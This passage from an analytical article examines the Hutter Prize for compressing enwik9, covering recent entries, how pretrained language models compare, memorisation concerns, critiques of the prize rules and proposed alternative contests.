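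Some of these gains also probably wouldn't carry over to other text. Fraser thinks recent entries are probably heavily overfitted to enwik9, unlike PAQ8. Code that parses tables and wiki links would still help with other Wikipedia articles, but the order of the articles applies only to enwik9.

### Submissions in 2026

*cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, is the clearest example of using a speedup to run a larger model. It builds on Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex, which is based on fx2-cmix. Fifteen optimisations made the code 76 per cent faster without skipping any weight updates, so work that would have taken 88 hours now takes 50. The developers used the time they saved to run an LSTM with 256 cells. If the extra time reduced size at the same rate as it did for cmix-hp's two added mixers, 76 per cent more time would yield a reduction of about 0.9 per cent, just under the minimum for an award.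 But an LSTM may well be a better use of the time than those mixers.

The program also includes a second, much smaller network, which the developers trained beforehand to correct the predictions. Its parameters take 23,002 bytes and count twice, so the network has to shorten the compressed text by more than 46,004 bytes, or about 0.04 per cent, to be worth including.

Neither cmix-lex nor cmix-obias is a record. At the end of April 2026, the prize site still named fx2-cmix as the latest winner and listed no entries from that year. A new winner would have needed a total size below 109,685,197 bytes. The cmix-obias documentation reports a successful decompression of the whole file but gives no total size. It is unclear whether anyone has won since April, but the jump in entries that Bowery reported in August makes a new record more likely.

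### Compression without the limits

Mahoney's benchmark doesn't limit time, memory or hardware, but it offers no prize money. In March 2026, the leader was nncp, a transformer by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, with 107,261,318 bytes. The full version of cmix was second with 108,244,767, and fx2-cmix was third. Removing the prize's limits therefore reduced the size by 2.8 per cent at best, compared with fx2-cmix. Cmix is the closer comparison because it uses the same method as fx2-cmix. Its result was 1.9 per cent smaller, but it needed 3.5 times as much memory and more than twice the time, possibly on a different machine.

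Like the prize entries, nncp starts with little knowledge and learns as it compresses. According to *nncp v2.1*, its two versions have 56 million and 187 million parameters, and a run takes a few days on a computer with one graphics chip. In Mahoney's figures, nncp's compressed enwik8 is 2.0 per cent larger than cmix's, but its compressed enwik9, which contains ten times as much text, is 1.2 per cent smaller. Hand-built models encode patterns in text that a transformer has to learn, and the larger file gives it more text to learn them from.

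These rankings soon changed. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* shows that at least 13 entries were ahead of nncp by the benchmark's update of 19 November 2026. The table compares four of those entries with cmix and fx2-cmix, with sizes in millions of bytes.

| Program | Size | Hardware | Hours to compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.35 | Four cores of an AMD server processor | 49 |
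| tufazip, second version | 105.39 | Two NVIDIA B200 chips | 175, excluding earlier training |
| DNA-4 | 105.55 | One NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 20, including training |
| nncp 3.2 | 107.26 | One NVIDIA RTX 3090 | 67 |
| cmix 21 | 108.24 | 31 GB of memory | 173 |
| fx2-cmix | 110.35 | 9 GB of memory | 76 |

Tufazip is the smallest entry that relies on a neural network alone. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a transformer with 163 million parameters in 12 layers. To avoid storing all of them, he trained a two-layer model in advance and stored it in 4.33 million bytes. The program copies those two layers until it has twelve, which then learn separately as the program reads the text. He also tried a six-layer starting model, which cut the compressed text to 99.17 million bytes, but storing its parameters brought the total above the 105.98 million he had reached with no stored model.

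Tom's Hardware reports that all 12 entries ahead of tufazip combine a transformer with hand-built models. Cmix-neif's total is 19 per cent below that of fx2-cmix, whereas nncp's lead in March was 2.8 per cent. Most of this improvement probably came from better methods rather than more computing power. Cmix-neif needs no graphics chip, and even if it kept all four cores busy, it did only about four times as much work as the prize would allow. The full version of cmix had gained less than 2 per cent from a comparable increase.

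Cmix-neif's running time is close to the prize's limits on the two official test machines, so its developers may have had the prize in mind, though Tom's Hardware does not mention an entry. A program of about that size that met all the prize's conditions would earn more than 90,000 euros under the prize's formula, over twice the total Hutter has paid since 2006.

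## What can a compression record say about progress in AI?

Between July 2019 and September 2024, the Hutter Prize record for enwik9 fell by 5 per cent. In roughly the same years, OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and its successors. The slow pace probably did not surprise Hutter, who wrote in the prize's FAQ that he expected an improvement of at most 1 per cent a year for about 20 years.

Much of the contrast comes from the difference in compute budgets. Training GPT-4 took about 11,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2, while prize entrants still have about 50 hours on one processor core. If the core performs 10^11 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of a modern one, an entrant can use 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP, or about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-2's training compute.

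File size also understates progress, because loss changes slowly with compute. The full version of cmix gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between running time and file size. It ran 2.3 times as long as fx2-cmix and produced a file 1.9 per cent smaller, so a 5 per cent reduction corresponds to about 9 times the running time. However, the baseline program, phda9, needed only about 23 hours according to the Hutter Prize site, and recent winners need about 50. Dividing 9 by the ratio of those times leaves a gain of about 4-fold in five years, or 1.3-fold a year. Estimating the trade-off from the two mixers added to cmix-hp instead gives 1.6-fold a year. Both figures are crude, but they are well below the 2.8-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

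### When a larger program pays for itself

The charge for program size keeps out the large pretrained models that account for most recent progress. Suppose that M extra bytes of program save s bits on every byte of text, and the text has D bytes. The saving is s × D / 8 bytes, so the larger program pays for itself only if

D > 8 × M / s

On enwik9, a saving of 0.05 bits per byte equals 6.25 MB, so the program can grow by at most that much. The prize counts most of the program twice, which halves the allowance to about 3.1 MB, or 3 million parameters at one byte each. A model that predicted every byte perfectly would save the full 0.886 bits per byte of the current record, or about 111 MB. No program larger than that could win, and the limit falls to about 55 MB when the program is counted twice.

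In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern considers a model that is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte. The model would make up for its extra size after 8 × 10^12 bits / 0.01 bits per byte = 8 × 10^14 bytes, or 800 TB of text, 800,000 times the length of enwik9. It would need even more text against a rival that learns as it reads, because the rival's predictions would keep improving and the saving per byte would shrink.

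In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off by training transformers of different sizes on enwik8 and adding the size of the parameters to the size of the compressed text. For each length of text there was a best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more to the total than they took off the compressed text. The best size was larger for longer texts. *L3TC* (2024) reports a similar limit for another kind of network trained on enwik8, where a version with 12 million parameters did no better on enwik9 than one with 3.2 million.

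### Pretrained models with free parameters

Delétang and colleagues also tested models that other developers had already trained on large amounts of text. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and Hutter was a co-author. They kept the parameters fixed, split enwik9 into 2,048-byte pieces and used each model's predictions for arithmetic coding. The table converts their results from percentages to megabytes, counting each parameter as two bytes, and adds the prize record for comparison.

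| Compressor | Compressed text (MB) | Text plus model or programs (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common compression program | 323 | 323 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on enwik8 | 170 | 177 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 113 | 2,113 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 89 | 14,089 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 83 | 140,083 |
| fx2-cmix, the 2024 prize record | 110 | 111 |

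The largest Chinchilla model achieves 0.66 bits per byte if its parameters are not counted, compared with 0.89 for the prize record. Counting its 140 GB of parameters makes the total 140 times the size of the original file. By the break-even rule, the model would match the record's total size only after compressing about 5 TB of similar text.

The model reached 83 MB even though it compressed each piece of text without the earlier ones as context, since carrying context over would have taken far too long. Gzip's output grew from 323 to 481 MB when Delétang and colleagues cut the text into the same pieces. Chinchilla also compressed images and speech better than the specialised formats PNG and FLAC, although its training data was mainly text. It can therefore pick up unfamiliar patterns within a couple of thousand bytes.

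Smaller pretrained models have since done well on enwik8. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, with a simple model that counts which tokens follow which, and compressed the file to 11,737,280 bytes, or 0.939 bits per byte. The last prize record for enwik8 was 1.223 bits per byte, but Tacconelli's figure leaves out the 500 MB of parameters, which are five times the size of the uncompressed file.

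Much of his improvement came from parts other than the language model, so a compression score can improve a great deal without any change in the model. On the first megabyte of enwik8, SmolLM2 alone needed 1.82 bits per byte when the coder rounded probabilities to multiples of 1/65,536. The coder had to reserve one such unit for each of the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary, which left only a quarter of the range for the actual predictions. Finer rounding cut the result to 1.30. Using the counting model alone wherever it was confident accounted for most of the further fall to 0.90.

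Even small pretrained models compress worse than the prize entries when their own size is counted. Tsai (2026) reported a new best for language models, compressing enwik9 to about 18 per cent of its size with parameters included and no additional training, compared with the prize record of 11 per cent.

### Why the scores are not comparable

A prize entry contains everything needed to recover the text. *StateSMix* (2026) points out that text compressed with a pretrained model can be recovered only by someone who has the same model. This hardly matters to someone who compresses many terabytes with one model, but it means the two kinds of score measure different things.

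Researchers also use different parts of the files. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) describes the convention for language models, which is to train on the first 90 MB of enwik8, adjust settings on the next 5 MB and report the loss on the last 5 MB. Its model reached 0.97 bits per character this way. That score leaves out the parameters and the losses early in training, which both count toward the size of a prize entry. *Diffuse to Compress* (2026) makes its final comparisons on only the first 10 MB of enwik8, and *Llamazip* (2025) samples a million tokens of enwik9 because compressing the whole file would take too long.

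Pretrained models may also have been trained on the file. Wikipedia was in Chinchilla's training data, and Tacconelli thinks enwik8 was almost certainly in SmolLM2's. A model that has memorized a passage can assign it a high probability without being any better at predicting new text. *Llamazip* suggests using this effect to detect whether a document was in a model's training data.

Tacconelli tested for memorisation with a British government report from October 2025, a year after SmolLM2's release. His program needed 0.72 bits per byte, less than on enwik8, and he concluded that memorisation had only a limited effect. But the report may be easier to predict than enwik8. The full version of cmix, which starts without pretraining, needed 1.15 bits per byte on the report, about the same as on enwik8, even though it had only a third of a megabyte to learn from. It needed 1.63 on the text of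 *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which is about half as long as the report. The experiment shows that pretraining helps on new text, but it doesn't show how much memorisation lowered the score on enwik8.

### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

Gwern accepts that counting the program's size towards the score stops cheating, but argues that it now makes the prize "practically irrelevant". Modern AI improves through large models, large collections of text and specialised chips, and the rules exclude all three. Hutter's main reply is that other tests are easy to corrupt. A public test text may appear in the training data, contestants may tune their programs on it, or a huge network may have been trained on the whole internet. The doubts about enwik8 and SmolLM2 are an example of this problem, and counting the program's size does protect against memorisation.

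Hutter also argues that counting the decompressor's size does not rule out large networks that learn while they compress. A contestant could even retrain the network from scratch each time the amount of text seen doubles. The runs would then process 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the file, which adds up to less than one full pass. This solves the size problem, but Hutter concedes that large transformers that learn this way have been too slow for the prize.

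The size of the file is harder to defend. The FAQ says that enwik9 contains about as much non-visual information as a typical adult knows, so a clever program should be able to extract any background knowledge it needs from the file. If this proves impossible, Hutter writes, the file is not representative and "larger sources should be used". The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, several thousand times as many as are in enwik9. The prize therefore measures how much a program can learn from a small amount of text. That is worth measuring, but a large part of recent progress has come from training on more text, which the prize does not measure.

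Hutter defends the time limit by saying that algorithmic advances can be achieved and measured in 100 hours as well as in 10,000. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this holds only for improvements whose gain is the same at every scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a short contest would underrate it. Similarly, according to the prize's own text, nncp lost to cmix on enwik8 but beat it on the larger enwik9.

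Hutter's argument for banning graphics chips amounts to the hardware lottery argument. He expects that chip makers would adapt if ideas that don't suit those chips kept winning on ordinary processors. This is a reasonable case for one contest with different hardware, but there is little sign that the prize has influenced chip design. The ban may also have done less harm than Gwern supposes, since cmix-neif, which includes a transformer, led Mahoney's unrestricted benchmark without a graphics chip.

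Counting the decompressor's size does much less to stop contestants from fitting their programs to Wikipedia's layout, which Fraser thinks recent winners have probably done. Hutter replies that people also wrote the tables and links, so they are part of human knowledge, and that filtering them out or using cleaner texts did not prove superior. His reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about specialisation. Counting the code ensures that any net saving reflects a real regularity in enwik9, but that regularity may exist nowhere else. The article order stored in fx2-cmix is an example.

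Gwern's last complaint is that in 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from making enwik8 and enwik9 convenient test files. Bowery answers that prize entries were predicting the next token long before this became popular, and that the prize is for scientific research, while Mahoney's benchmark serves technology. Bowery is right about the timing, but Shannon had studied next-letter prediction in 1951, and being early isn't evidence of influence. In 2023, Bowery also suggested that a program that fully comprehended Wikipedia would be at least about as truthful as ChatGPT. No winning program is close to that, so the claim is about a hypothetical compressor and gives no reason to value a 1 per cent gain today. Fraser thinks better entries may yet feed back into machine learning.

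### Does better compression go with better performance?

The best evidence for a link between compression and ability comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, who compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how well each model compressed web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, about 100 million characters of each. They used the newest text available, which the models were less likely to have seen. Every model had a context window of 1,900 tokens, and they measured bits per character because bits per token depend on the tokeniser.

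The correlation between the average benchmark score and bits per character was −0.93, where −1 is a perfect straight line. Scores were typically about 3 percentage points from the line. The relation depended on matching the text to the task. Compression of ordinary web pages was a much weaker guide to mathematical ability, and the same was true of code and general knowledge.

Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because the models had apparently trained on some of the test questions. They also studied only base models, which have not gone through post-training. Post-training changes a model so that it no longer predicts arbitrary text well. We can therefore learn little from the study about the reasoning abilities that developers now add by reinforcement learning.

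The correlation is also partly due to size. The models had between 1.3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and larger models with more training tend to be better at both compression and benchmarks. The narrower question for a prize record is whether a method that slightly lowers the loss at a fixed budget also improves performance on tasks. Three studies from 2026 come closer to answering it, with mixed results.

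*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text, at several model sizes. When performance was plotted against bits per byte on new text, all the runs fell on one curve, so the loss predicted performance whatever the training method. On the harder tests, though, performance was measured by the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer. That is also a kind of compression, so the link is less surprising than one between compression and correct answers would be.

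*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studied models with 150 million parameters. All seven models trained on altered text had a higher average accuracy than the one trained on unaltered text, but their ranking by loss differed from their ranking by accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy, and the individual tests were too noisy to separate methods that close together.

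The third study, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. The value that gave the lowest loss in pretraining did not always give the best model after further training on reasoning tasks. In three of the five groups of models, some with a lower pretraining loss ended up worse at those tasks than others with a higher loss.

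Successive enwik9 records differ by 1.0 to 1.6 per cent. In the study of models with 150 million parameters, loss did not reliably show which of two models was better when their losses differed by only 0.05, which is 1.3 per cent of a loss of about 3.9. If compression programs behave like small transformers in this respect, one new record is weak evidence of better general ability, and a record 20 per cent smaller than the last would be much stronger evidence.

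None of these studies tested a context-mixing program, though one could be tested. Any compressor implies a probability for each possible continuation of a text, because a continuation that adds n bits to the compressed size has a probability of about 2^(−n). Delétang and colleagues used this to continue texts and images with gzip, and the images were much noisier than Chinchilla's. The same method could let fx2-cmix answer multiple-choice questions, which would test Hutter's claim more directly than another record would.

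### Proposed replacements

Gwern doubts that a small change to the size rule could allow large models without also allowing memorisation, and proposes testing on text that doesn't exist yet. Contestants would train on a public snapshot of Wikipedia and submit a frozen program. The organisers would run it on a standard machine with a fixed compute budget, perhaps monthly, and score its predictions of the edits people had made since it was submitted. Filtering could remove vandalism and edit wars.

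The second part of the proposal lets entrants build on the current best system, the champion. Each program would see the champion's forecast before making its own, and the score would count only what it added:

score = sum of log2(entrant's probability / champion's probability)

The score is summed over the text that appeared. If the champion gives the next word a probability of 0.5 and the entrant gives it 0.6, the entrant scores log2(0.6 / 0.5), or 0.26 bits. A copy of the champion scores zero. Gwern expects this scoring to reward methods that find the champion's remaining errors, and suggests a possible bonus for correct predictions that no rival made.

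The proposal would keep memorised answers out without counting program size in the score, and it would let today's leading models compete. But it fixes only the compute used to run the programs. A company could win by spending ten times as much on training, so readers could not tell better methods from bigger budgets unless entrants also reported their training compute. Entrants could also edit Wikipedia after submitting to make it match their predictions, which is impossible with a file from 2006.

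A new text each month would also break the long series of results on one target, which is the prize's main advantage for measuring algorithmic progress. The organisers could restore some of that advantage by running past winning programs on each new text.

Existing contests make other compromises. OpenAI's Parameter Golf capped program size instead of counting each byte towards the score. It scored entries on held-out text, so contestants gained nothing by fitting a program to the exact file they trained on. But more than 2,000 submissions against one test set create the danger Hutter describes, that some entries will do well partly by luck or by tuning to the test. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) tests general-purpose compressors with at most 8 GB of memory. Testing general-purpose compressors removes much of the incentive to specialise in Wikipedia,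 but large pretrained models still don't fit within the memory limit.
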